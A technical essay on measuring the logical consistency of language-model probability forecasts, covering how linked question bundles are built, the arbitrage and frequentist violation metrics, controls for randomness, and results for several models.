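ForecastBench has probably stopped adding combination questions. Its slides for the 2025 ICLR conference (ForecastBench, 2025) still listed 500 ordinary and 500 combination questions per round, but later descriptions don't include the combination questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, which takes examples from the round of 28 September 2025, lists two types of binary question, with 250 per round coming from datasets. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes rounds of 500 questions, half from markets and half from datasets, and Epoch AI also names only those two types.

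*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) still uses the combination questions, treating each as a set of yes-or-no subquestions. The paper studies whether several weaker forecasters can together outperform a stronger one.

A tester could also look for links among existing questions, for instance when two prediction markets cover different thresholds for the same quantity. Yuan and colleagues, whose own method takes such links as given, suggest training a model to find and label them.

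### Working through one pair

Two questions that Paleka and colleagues publish in full can illustrate how a template builds a bundle. One is "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", from Metaculus. The other is "Will Russia launch a manned mission to the Moon before 2030?", which GPT-4o wrote.

Both have conflicting dates. The title of the Mars question implies a deadline at the end of 2029, but the body accepts a landing up to 31 December 2030. The body of the Moon question requires success before 1 January 2030, but its resolution date is 31 December 2030. A tester has to settle these conflicts before combining anything. If the bodies take priority, the templates would produce something like this:

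| Question | Title | Answer is yes if | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | Will SpaceX land people on Mars by the end of 2030? | At least one person lands alive and goes outside on the surface, with public proof | 31 December 2030 |
| Moon | Will Russia land people on the Moon before 2030? | The crew lands and returns safely; a joint mission counts if Russians are among those who land | 31 December 2029 |
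| Mars or Moon | Will either of the following occur: (a) SpaceX lands people on Mars by the end of 2030; (b) Russia lands people on the Moon before 2030? | At least one event meets its own criteria by its own deadline | 31 December 2030 |
| Mars and Moon | Will both of the following occur: (a) and (b), as above? | Both events meet their own criteria by their own deadlines | 31 December 2030 |
| Mars given Moon | Given that Russia lands people on the Moon before 2030, will SpaceX land people on Mars by the end of 2030? | The Mars landing meets its criteria; there is no answer if the Moon landing doesn't happen | 31 December 2030 |

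The "or" bundle consists of Mars, Moon, and "Mars or Moon". The conditional bundle consists of Moon, "Mars given Moon", and "Mars and Moon". GPT-4o writes the titles and bodies, while ordinary code sets each compound question's resolution date, usually to the latest date among its base questions.

The forecaster sees each question on its own, so the compound question has to repeat the criteria and deadlines of both base questions. If a forecaster gives 2% to Mars and 1% to Moon, its forecast for "Mars or Moon" must be between 2% and 3%. If GPT-4o had given both events the later deadline, a Russian landing during 2030 would also count. If the forecaster gave such a landing a further 2% chance, it could reasonably answer 4%, and the check would wrongly report a contradiction.

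Questions in the conditional bundle are more natural when the earlier event is the condition. Asking whether Russia will reach the Moon given a Mars landing is valid in probability theory, but the Mars landing could come a year after everyone knows whether Russia reached the Moon.

Paleka and colleagues considered a simpler format that would list the two original questions with their criteria and then state the logical operation. No details would be lost, because nothing would be rewritten. They decided against it partly because forecasters might respond differently to such an unnatural format. They also wanted questions that a future language model could judge for overall plausibility as well as for simple logical relations. Their choice makes the test more realistic but also more dependent on good rewriting, which they thought only the newest models of 2024 could do.

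### How the wording goes wrong

"Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to choose between P and Q, so the instructions for GPT-4o recommend the form "Will either of the following occur: (a) … (b) …?" wherever confusion is possible. They also forbid titles such as "Is the following true?", which make no sense without the body.

A negation can miss some of the cases where the original question resolves to no. Someone might write the opposite of the Mars question as "Will SpaceX's attempt to land people on Mars by the end of 2030 fail?" But the original also resolves to no if SpaceX never makes an attempt, which is a likely outcome. A good forecaster might give 2% to a successful landing and 5% to a failed attempt. The total is 7% instead of 100%, which looks like a huge violation, although both forecasts are sensible. The safest negation resolves to yes in every case where the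 original resolves to no, even if the wording is a little clumsy.

Partitions can have the same problem, and it is easier to miss. For example, Karger and colleagues have a question template about whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. A language model might complete the partition with "rises by less than 10%" and "falls", but leave out the possibility that the number stays the same. If a forecaster gives that outcome a 30% chance, its forecasts for the three questions should add up to only 70%. Adding a final question that covers every other outcome would fix this. If the categories overlap instead, a forecaster's probabilities can correctly add up to more than 100%.

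If the wording of a partition leaves out a possible outcome, it lowers every competent forecaster's total. So when several different forecasters give totals well below 100% on the same partition, the tester should reread the questions before blaming the forecasters. The partition may still be sound, because language models can share a bias.

If a conditional question's condition fails, the tester has no outcome to score. That will almost certainly happen with "Mars given Moon", because Russia is very unlikely to land people on the Moon before 2030.

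A condition may also turn out to be false before the test is run. The US midterms took place in November 2026, so one of the two conditions in the bundle about space-industry revenue is now false. A forecaster that knows the result has to imagine that the election went the other way, which is a different task from the one the researchers set in 2024. Testers who reuse old bundles need to remove such questions.

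### Checking the finished bundles

Paleka and colleagues gave each finished bundle to a verifier, another call to GPT-4o with instructions specific to the relation. The instructions for consequence include a rejected example which infers that Asia will have at least 3 billion residents if at least half of the world's population lives there by 2050. That inference requires an assumption about the size of the world's population. The verifier also had to reject pairs in which the second question was merely vaguer than the first, such as a pair whose second question replaces a numerical definition of an epidemic with "a large number of people".

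The instructions also mark as valid the inference that a computer that can receive emails must be connected to the internet. That is usually true, but an office network can deliver email internally without an internet connection, so the example relies on the kind of extra assumption that the verifier is supposed to reject. Paleka and colleagues report an error rate for the answers that Perplexity looked up, but not for the bundles that the verifier approved.

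In the earlier work by Fluri and colleagues, people did more of the checking. The forecasting test had 380 items:

- 175 questions paired with their negations
- 104 questions with three paraphrases each
- 50 series about quantities that can only rise or only fall
- 51 bundles for Bayes' rule

The resulting set has 1,220 separately worded questions. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and helped with the series and the Bayes bundles, and the researchers removed bad paraphrases and low-quality series by hand. They warn that they may have missed some paraphrases that could be read as describing a different event. In their banana example, one version says "by 2035" and the other "before 2035", and some readers would include 2035 only in the first.

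By 2026 a language model could do nearly all of this work. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model released that April, write related questions for 1,587 ForecastBench questions. It wrote almost 10,000, about eight times as many as in Fluri and colleagues' entire forecasting test. A second language-model call, the judge, then decided whether the questions in each group were related as intended.

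| Type of group | Written | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1,581 | 1,580 | 0.1% |
| Nested chain | 1,587 | 1,562 | 1.6% |
| Partition into three or more events | 404 | 369 | 8.7% |

The partitions had by far the highest rejection rate, which fits with how hard they are to write. A partition must cover every possible outcome exactly once, whereas negating a question only requires getting one boundary right.

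High approval rates would mean little if the judge approved everything, so Yuan and colleagues also read 50 randomly chosen approved groups of each type. They found no errors. To work out what this implies, suppose that a share p of the approved groups is faulty. The chance that a random group is correct is 1 − p, so the chance that all 50 are correct is (1 − p)⁵⁰. If 1% of the groups were faulty, reviewers would find no errors in 50 about 61% of the time. If 10% were faulty, that would happen only about 0.5% of the time. Setting the chance to 5% gives

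(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

An error rate above 5.8% would therefore have produced at least one error in the sample more than 95% of the time. The true rate could be zero, but at this upper bound, about 92 of the 1,580 approved negation pairs would be faulty. Pooling all 150 groups lowers the bound to 1.98%, but that treats the three types as equally common, when only about a tenth of the approved groups are partitions, the type the judge rejected most often.

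The bound may also be too optimistic for questions from prediction markets. About 85% of the test questions came from datasets, where a fixed template produces simple questions about whether a number will rise or fall. Such questions are easier to negate than a market question with several paragraphs of criteria. If the sample had the same mix, only about eight of the 50 negations came from markets, and finding no errors in eight is compatible with an error rate of up to 31%. A tester who mainly uses market questions should audit those separately.

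The amount of checking needed depends on how often the forecaster fails. A 5.8% error rate in the questions can't explain the result if the forecaster violates half of the bundles, but it could account for every violation if the forecaster violates only 3%. To bring the upper bound on the error rate below 1%, reviewers would have to read 299 bundles without finding an error. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000.

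Testers can save time by reading only the bundles on which the forecaster failed, since false alarms can occur only there. With a violation rate of 3%, a test of 3,000 bundles would leave 90 to read. Fluri and colleagues expected that testers would need this kind of review as models improved and real contradictions became rarer. It can't catch faulty questions that let an inconsistent forecaster pass, so a random audit of the remaining bundles is still useful.

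## Collecting the forecasts and scoring violations

Once the bundles are ready, the tester has to decide how to ask the questions and how large a contradiction must be to count as a violation. Both decisions can greatly affect the result.

### One conversation or several

Most testers start a new conversation for each question so the model can't adjust one answer to match another. Andrews and Sarkar do this because it resembles ordinary use, where different people ask related questions in sessions that share no context.

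Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared the two arrangements by testing three models on 30 scenarios based on ForecastBench questions, ten each for negation, paraphrase and chains of six nested events. When each question had its own conversation, more than half of the scenarios produced a violation for almost every combination of model and relation. When all of a scenario's questions were in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for its smaller Gemma 4. The researchers conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that lasts from one conversation to the next.

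The scoring was strict and counted any deviation as a violation. Gemini gave 50% to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election and 55% to anyone else winning, a 5-point excess that most testers would let pass. Some of the question pairs are also faulty. In one, the questions are whether Elon Musk will be removed as Tesla's chief executive and whether he will still hold the job on 1 January 2027, but the answer to both is no if he resigns before then. These problems inflate the violation rates, but they were present in both arrangements, so they don't explain the difference between the arrangements.

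A tester can also put all the questions in a single message. When Andrews and Sarkar did this with 14 events about a stock's next-day return, the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, almost disappeared. Pairing each event with its complement also helped, but pairing events that were neither complements nor nested made the forecasts less coherent. Sharing a message therefore helps only if the questions obviously constrain each other.

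Asking linked questions in separate conversations tests whether the answers people receive on different occasions are consistent, while asking them in one conversation tests whether the model can apply the rules when it sees the questions side by side. A forecaster can pass the shared test and still give contradictory numbers to two colleagues who ask separately. But if an organization always requests a table of forecasts at once, the shared test better reflects how it uses the model.

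In either case, the rest of the prompt should stay the same from question to question. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details, such as a user's remark that their "gut says the probability is around 70%", can increase incoherence tenfold.

### Repeated queries

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Fluri and colleagues asked each question three times at temperature 0 and six times at temperature 0.5, and used the median answer. They repeated questions even at temperature 0 because the answers from OpenAI's models still varied a little. An occasional wild answer has little effect on the median.

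A single answer shows what one user would get, while a median or mean shows the model's typical answer. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation on one run, then 50% and 40% on the next. Each run violates the negation condition by ten points, but the averages are 50% and 50%, which are consistent. A tester who averages the forecasts before scoring them will therefore report no violation, while one who scores each run and averages the scores will report ten points. Andrews and Sarkar score each of five runs separately, and note that averaging the forecasts first can never give a larger arbitrage profit than averaging the scores.

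### Extracting the number

Fluri and colleagues had the model reason first and then give its number on a marked last line, and they discarded any response without a valid number there. Paleka and colleagues used two kinds of forecaster. One had to return only a number between 0 and 1. The other could reason freely, because the researchers worried that a rigid format might weaken the reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini then extracted the probability from its text. If GPT-4o-mini misreads a number, the error looks like an inconsistency in the forecaster.

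The prompt for the reasoning forecaster also mistakenly asks for a small probability if the question is unlikely to resolve to no, instead of yes. Most models probably followed the intended meaning, but one that followed the instruction literally would have given low probabilities to likely events.

Yuan and colleagues calculate the forecast differently for the model that reconciles conflicting forecasts. That model answers only yes or no, and they use the probability it gave each word. If it had a 60% chance of producing "yes" and a 20% chance of producing "no", its forecast is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. This method avoids rounding but requires access to the model's word probabilities. It also measures how readily the model says yes, which may differ from the probability the model would state.

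Rounding can cause small violations. Fluri and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 often answered in multiples of 5%. Rounding this way can shift each forecast by up to 2.5 percentage points and the sum of a negation pair by up to five. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, which limits the effect of rounding on their measure to 0.00005.

### Simple distances

Fluri and colleagues gave each relation its own measure of violation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and called a violation "strong" if its score exceeded 0.2.

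| Relation | Size of the violation |
|---|---|
| Negation | Distance between the sum of the two forecasts and 1 |
| Paraphrase | Largest difference between any two of the four versions |
| Monotonicity over time | (1 − ρ) / 2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the order they should have |
| Bayes' rule | Square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation |

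These measures are easy to compute, but a score on one can't easily be compared with a score on another. A score of 0.2 is a gap of 20 points for negation but only four points for Bayes' rule, because the Bayes' rule measure takes the square root of the gap, and the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. The monotonicity measure uses only the order of the forecasts, so if the forecasts for two neighbouring years in a series of five are out of order, the score is 0.05 whether the forecast 100-metre record gets worse by a hundredth of a second or by a whole second.

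Paleka and colleagues object that the negation measure also treats very different errors alike. Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation add up to 1.1, and forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so both pairs score 0.1. The first pair implies chances of 50% and 60% that the event won't happen. The second implies 11% and 1%, a difference that would matter a lot to someone buying insurance against that outcome.

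### The arbitrage metric

Paleka and colleagues replaced these separate measures with the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. This needs some limit on the bets, because a trader facing fixed, contradictory prices could make an unlimited profit by buying more and more tickets. They therefore treat the forecaster as a logarithmic market maker, a device introduced by the economist Robin Hanson. It quotes a price for each event and changes the price as people trade. A trader who moves the price from q to p receives

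log p − log q if the event happens, and
log(1 − p) − log(1 − q) if it doesn't.

The logarithms are natural, and the amounts are in dollars for a market with a subsidy of one dollar. A negative amount is a loss.

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 and 0.4 to two wordings of the same event. The trader moves both prices to a common value p and earns

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 to two equivalent questions about the same event. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, replacing both forecasts with p changes the total score by 2 log p − log 0.7 − log 0.4 if the event happens, and by 2 log(1 − p) − log 0.3 − log 0.6 if it doesn't.

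| Both prices moved to | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it doesn't | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | −0.113 | 0.329 | −0.113 |
| 0.550 | 0.077 | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 0.555 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 0.600 | 0.251 | −0.118 | −0.118 |

A higher p increases the profit if the event happens and reduces it if the event doesn't. The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two, so it is largest where they are equal:

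(p / (1 − p))² = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 1.556.

The square root of 1.556 is about 1.247, so p = 1.247 / 2.247 ≈ 0.555. The trader secures 0.095, or about nine and a half cents, whatever happens. For any two forecasts a and b of the same event, the same steps give

V = −2 log(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))).

For negation, let a be the forecast for the event and b the forecast for its negation. The second forecast implies a probability of 1 − b for the event, so the trader can treat the pair as two forecasts of one event, a and 1 − b. Replacing b with 1 − b in the formula gives

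V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The two pairs that looked alike now have different scores:

- For 0.5 and 0.6, V = −2 log(√0.20 + √0.30) ≈ 0.010.
- For 0.89 and 0.01, V = −2 log(√0.8811 + √0.0011) ≈ 0.057.

A gap one tenth as large gives a score about one hundredth as large, so small gaps count for very little. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51, for example, score only about 0.0001. A forecaster that gives 0 to one wording of an event and 1 to another gets an infinite score. A tester who averages scores therefore has to keep forecasts slightly away from 0 and 1, or one such bundle will dominate the average.

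The metric also has a meaning that doesn't involve betting. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes it as the amount by which an adversary could be sure of improving the forecasts, whatever happens. Improvement is measured by the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Replacing both forecasts, 0.7 and 0.4, with 0.555 raises the total score by 0.095 whether or not the event happens. The guarantee covers only the total, because the forecast of 0.7 scores better than its replacement if the event happens.

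The greater weight on errors near 0 and 1 comes from using logarithms. Paleka and colleagues' definition allows other scoring rules, including the Brier score. With the Brier score, the guaranteed profit for a negation pair is half the squared gap, (a + b − 1)² / 2, which is 0.005 for both of the pairs above. Yuan and colleagues' measure for negation is the squared gap, so it also treats the two pairs alike. A tester who cares about rare events has a reason to prefer logarithms, but the Dutch book argument doesn't require them.

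Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake at one unit and keep prices fixed. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return, and 0.8167 to the combined range. The separate forecasts add up to only 0.7833, so a trader can buy a third of a unit on each part, sell a third of a unit on the whole, and make (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3 ≈ 0.011. A linear program finds the best such bets for any number of linked events. The two negation pairs again score the same under this measure, at 0.05 each. Because the scales differ, testers can't compare these profits directly with Paleka and colleagues' scores.

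### Conditional questions and the remaining relations

The conditional relation involves three forecasts: a for P, b for "Q given P", and c for "P and Q". Three outcomes are possible: both events happen, only P happens, or P doesn't happen and the market maker cancels the bets on "Q given P". Making the trader's profit equal in all three gives

V = −2 log(√(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c))).

This is the paraphrase formula applied to ab and c, the two probabilities the forecaster has in effect given to "P and Q". A forecaster that answers 50% to every question has ab = 0.25 and c = 0.5, so it scores about 0.069. The trader raises the price of P to about 0.58 and the price of "Q given P" to about 0.63, and lowers the price of "P and Q" to their product, about 0.37.

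For most of the other relations, the algebra becomes unmanageable, so Paleka and colleagues use a numerical method. It starts from the forecaster's prices and changes them in small steps, chosen so that the trader's profit grows equally in every possible outcome. When no such step remains, the prices are consistent, and the trader's total profit is the score.

All the scores are in dollars, so a tester can add or average them across relations. But larger bundles give the trader more markets to profit from. Four wordings with forecasts of 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4 score 0.19, twice as much as two wordings with 0.7 and 0.4, although the forecaster is no more inconsistent.

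### The frequentist metric

Paleka and colleagues' other metric tests whether a violation is larger than ordinary estimation error would produce. It is based on a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the future n times and reports the fraction of simulations in which the event happens. If the event's true probability is T, the report has a standard deviation of √(T(1 − T) / n). With 400 simulations and a true probability of 50%, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points.

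For an event and its negation, the true probabilities add up to 1, so any gap in the forecasts comes from the two errors. If the errors are independent, their variances add up. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the metric uses the forecasts in their place:

v = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both forecasts are 0 or 1. The number of simulations, n, doesn't appear in v and affects only the threshold. Paleka and colleagues set n to 400, which gives σ = 1/√n = 0.05, and allow 2.58 standard deviations, the usual limit for a 99% test. The threshold is therefore 2.58 × 0.05 = 0.129.

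For the other equalities, the metric also divides the gap in the equation by the error that the model predicts. For inequalities, a bundle passes automatically if the forecasts are within the allowed range. Otherwise, the metric treats the broken limit as an equality.

The error model isn't a realistic description of a language model. The metric in effect assumes that a forecaster runs a fresh set of 400 simulations for each question, since one that used the same set for both would never contradict itself. Paleka and colleagues describe the figure of 400 as a way to set how strict the test is, not as an estimate of any forecaster's noise, and they leave measuring the noise of particular forecasters to later work. The 99% therefore doesn't mean that a flagged forecaster has a 99% chance of being inconsistent.

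### Where to draw the line

For the arbitrage metric, Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation, which is roughly the score for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 on an event and its negation. They chose the frequentist metric's settings to give nearly the same cutoff, so that the shares of bundles failing each metric would be comparable.

| Forecasts for event and negation | Simple distance | Arbitrage (limit 0.01) | Frequentist (limit 0.129) |
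|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001: pass | 0.014: pass |
| 0.50 and 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.008: pass | 0.128: pass |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010: fail | 0.143: fail |
| 0.95 and 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.009: pass | 0.134: fail |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.057: fail | 0.303: fail |
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.095: fail | 0.447: fail |

The two metrics agree for forecasts near 50% but can disagree elsewhere, as with the pair 0.95 and 0.10. They can differ more on other relations. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 60% of the "but" bundles from prediction markets under the arbitrage metric and 79% under the frequentist one.

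The threshold for serious inconsistency, a total of 110%, doesn't come from probability theory. A threshold of 105% would be just as defensible and would produce more violations. Testers should therefore report the share of bundles above several thresholds, along with the average score. A comparison between two forecasters is more convincing if it holds at every threshold.

### Separating inconsistency from randomness

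A forecaster that gives different answers to the same question will also contradict itself on linked questions. Fluri and colleagues argue that highly random answers are unreliable and can fairly be counted as inconsistent when the stakes are high. The tester still needs to know whether randomness caused a contradiction, because averaging several answers can reduce randomness but won't remove a contradiction that persists across repeated answers.

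As a control, they replaced the four wordings in each paraphrase bundle with four repeats of one wording. Each of the four answers was still a median, and nothing else changed. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations in 6% of these bundles, compared with about 30% when the wording varied. They concluded that randomness accounts for less than 20% of the strong violations.

That estimate is rough. With 104 questions, 6% is only about six bundles, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 12%, and the share due to chance anywhere from about 7% to 40%. The published control also covers only GPT-3.5-turbo and paraphrase.

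Newer work suggests that some forecasters are much more random than others. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five runs 95% of the time, so averaging helped only slightly. Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of their GPT-5.1 forecaster, which reduced violations by about 42% for negations and partitions combined and by 53% for nested chains. Averaging ten independent runs should reduce the squared size of violations by 90% if they are pure noise, so the 42% reduction implies that a little under half of the violation in the combined group was noise and the rest was stable. The GPT-5.1 forecaster could be noisier because it searches the web, and different runs may find different articles.

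Repeated answers can be highly correlated overall and still vary enough to make consistent forecasts look inconsistent. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) obtained three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance was between responses rather than between repeats. If probability forecasts with a standard deviation of 25 points had the same split, the noise in each answer would have a standard deviation of five points, enough to push some consistent pairs over a ten-point limit.

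Wording is another source of variation. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which studied moral judgements instead of forecasts, found that 40% of repeated questions got identical answers every time, even at temperature 1. Repeating a question can't average out an effect that its wording produces on every run. *Latent Coherence* (2026) therefore asks some of its questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that…" and "Estimate the probability that…". It measures how much the violation varies across the wordings of each item and averages this over all items. It uses the result to estimate how much wording still affects a three-wording average, and subtracts that amount from the variation between items' averages. The remainder is the variation in stable incoherence from item to item. An error that is the same on every item doesn't show up in that variation, so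 the tester also needs the average violation.

A tester today could combine these methods as follows:

1. Ask every question in a bundle at least five times, in separate conversations, with the same prompt, model version and search settings. Use a different random seed each time if the provider allows it.
2. Score pairs of repeats as if they were a bundle. For negation, take one answer to the original question and subtract a second answer to it from 1, as a stand-in for the forecast on the negation. The share of these pairs that fail at the chosen threshold is the failure rate due to randomness alone.
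3. Ask a sample of the questions in several wordings that mean the same thing. A negation changes both the wording and the event, so this shows how much of a violation could come from wording.
4. Replace the assumed noise in the frequentist metric with the measured noise. If the k answers to each question have means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the gap for a negation pair, in standard errors, is |m₁ + m₂ − 1| / √((s₁² + s₂²) / k).
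5. Compare forecasters on the same bundles. *Latent Coherence* takes the difference between two models on each item, randomly flips the signs of these differences 20,000 times, and checks how often chance alone produces as large an average. It also corrects for making 21 such comparisons.

Suppose the mean forecasts are 50% and 60%, and repeated answers to each question have a standard deviation of four points. With one answer per question, the ten-point gap is only 1.8 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With ten answers per question, the gap is 5.6 standard errors, too large to reasonably attribute to chance. If all the repeats are identical, the formula divides by zero, and the tester has to use a fixed tolerance at least large enough to cover rounding.

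## What the checks found in language-model forecasters

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4's forecasts were inconsistent far less often than GPT-3.5-turbo's on negations, but only slightly less often on Bayes' rule. The table gives the share of bundles with a strong violation (a score above 0.2).

| Relation | Bundles | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
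| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The Bayes' rule percentages are 35 and 30 bundles out of 51, a difference that could easily be chance. The scoring also makes Bayes' rule look harder than it is, because it allowed a gap of only four points, compared with 20 for negation. Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning the presidency, a 40% chance of winning the popular vote, and an 80% chance of winning the presidency if it wins the popular vote. The party's chance of winning the popular vote, given that it wins the presidency, should then be 64%. An answer of 55% would count as a strong violation.

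At the end of 2024, Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini. Most answered 500 bundles for each relation, 200 of which came from prediction-market questions. On the prediction-market bundles, o1-mini exceeded the limit for 58% of negations and 56% of paraphrases. OpenAI had trained o1-mini to reason at length before answering, and *Revealed Rationality* points out that this reasoning did not prevent substantial violations.

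A model fails a check when its arbitrage score exceeds 0.01. That limit allows a gap of about ten percentage points between forecasts near 50%, but much less near 0 or 100%, so a model that gives 3% to one wording of a question and 8% to another fails. Gaps of the same size will therefore cause more failures in a question set with many unlikely events.

### How the probability is obtained

By 2026, researchers were also checking the confidence that models express in factual answers. These checks show how much a result can depend on how the tester obtains the probability, though they don't test forecasting. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) had a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family answer each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times. After each answer, they asked the model how likely that answer was to be right. Only one answer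 to each question can be right, so the confidence in all the different answers should add up to 1. On average, the total differed from 1 by about 5, because the model was nearly certain of answers that contradicted each other.

Such extreme confidence can also hide violations. Matta and colleagues used two-step questions, such as where the director of a particular film was born. Supplying the director's name can't make the question harder, so the model's confidence shouldn't fall, but its stated confidence fell on 4.9% of questions. This rate was low only because the model was close to 100% confident with or without the name. When the researchers instead measured confidence as the share of the 16 answers that agreed with each other, the violation rate rose to 31.0%. Chance probably accounts for some of these violations, since a share based on 16 answers can easily be off by ten points.

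In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026, with Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model whose reasoning mode they switched off. Jev is a "typed-decision" model, which answers a yes-or-no question with a probability instead of text. The test used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. They obtained Qwen's probabilities both by asking it to state a number and by reading off the probabilities it gave to the words "yes" and "no".

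| 480 negation pairs | Jev | Qwen, stated number | Qwen, word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap from 100% | 6.4 points | 12.2 points | 29.3 points |
| Pairs with a gap above 10 points | 19.0% | 11.9% | 66.5% |
| "Yes" to both questions | 31 | 47 | 4 |
| "No" to both questions | 1 | 10 | 196 |

The two methods revealed opposite errors in Qwen. It often rejected both a statement and its negation when judged by its word probabilities, but more often accepted both when it stated a number. About 70% of the stated numbers were either 0.95 or 0.05. Most pairs passed because 0.95 and 0.05 add up to exactly 1, but when both answers were 0.95, the sum was too high by 0.90.

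Jev's errors were smaller but systematic. Its negation gaps were about five times as large as its randomness alone would produce. It gave single labels an average probability of 38.0%, although the average must be 33.3% when exactly one of three labels applies. This 4.7-point excess counts once in a negation pair but three times in a partition, so Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 114%. A model with a small, steady bias can therefore do fairly well on negation and much worse on partitions.

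Some models seem to do better still on negation. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills found that GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement added up to 1 almost perfectly, and argued that it appears to have a consistent internal model of probability. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) dispute this in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They gave 29 models yes-or-no questions about words such as "probably" and "might", such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. Accuracy on questions with the same meaning differed by up to 64 percentage points, depending on how the researchers worded the negation. However, they didn't test GPT-5, and a model could give consistent numbers and still misread verbal questions, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one.

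### Recent models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including some of the newest, such as Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They gave each model a stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 linked events involving the next day's return. They did this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

Their arbitrage profit is the smallest number of percentage points such that the forecasts can be made coherent without moving any of them further than that. It averaged 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. For a single negation pair, these figures would correspond to gaps of 0.4 and 40 points between the sum of the two probabilities and 100%.

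On this test, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model released in August 2025, was more coherent than the flagship models of 2026. It isn't necessarily better at applying the rules of probability, because every model ran with its provider's default reasoning setting, and some may have reasoned much longer than others before answering.

GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the questions were linked in more complicated ways. Adding questions about two stocks at once raised its average incoherence score by 0.24 points. Extra questions can only raise this score, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of the same size. In one kind of set, the joint events covered every way one of the simpler events could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In the other, the joint events were spread across several simpler events. The first kind scored 0.10 points higher for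 two stocks and 0.21 points higher for two days.

For single days two, five and ten years ahead, the average was between 0.7 and 0.8 points, more than three times the next-day figure. This is still small, because a ten-point gap in a negation pair would count as five points on the same scale. Stock returns are probably a favourable case, because the model starts every question from the same 60 past returns.

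### Shared conversations and reasoning

Contradictions were much larger on the political and economic questions that Filbry and colleagues took from ForecastBench. The table shows some of the examples they published from separate conversations.

| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 4 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026; it doesn't | 35%; 88% | 15%; 80% | 20%; 90% |
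| At least 1,000 deaths in an India–Pakistan conflict before 2027; the death toll reaches four figures | 3%; 10% | 20%; 10% | 20%; 10% |
| Nvidia's share price closes below a threshold on any day in 2026; it closes below one $10 lower | 80%; 90% | 70%; 80% | 30%; 60% |

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate violations, so the pairs aren't typical. But all the answers except Gemma's about Taiwan would also fail under Paleka and colleagues' more lenient limit. One of the test's faulty pairs treats courts "blocking" restrictions on postal ballots as the same as "striking down" the restrictions, although a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

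Of the three models, Qwen 2.5 (2024) doesn't reason before answering, while Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and Gemma 4 (2026) do. Violation rates in separate conversations were still high for nearly all of them, so neither newer models nor reasoning solved the problem. However, ten scenarios per relation may be too few to detect a moderate improvement.

Violations were much rarer when Filbry and colleagues asked the linked questions in one conversation. Each model could then see its earlier answers, so it could make a negation pair consistent by subtracting its first answer from 100%. If the first answer was wrong, the second would be wrong by the same amount.

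Asking questions together doesn't always make the answers more consistent. Li and colleagues also sent Jev all ten questions about a text in a single request, and its average negation gap stayed at 6.4 points. Jev may answer each question without using the others, but TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's design.

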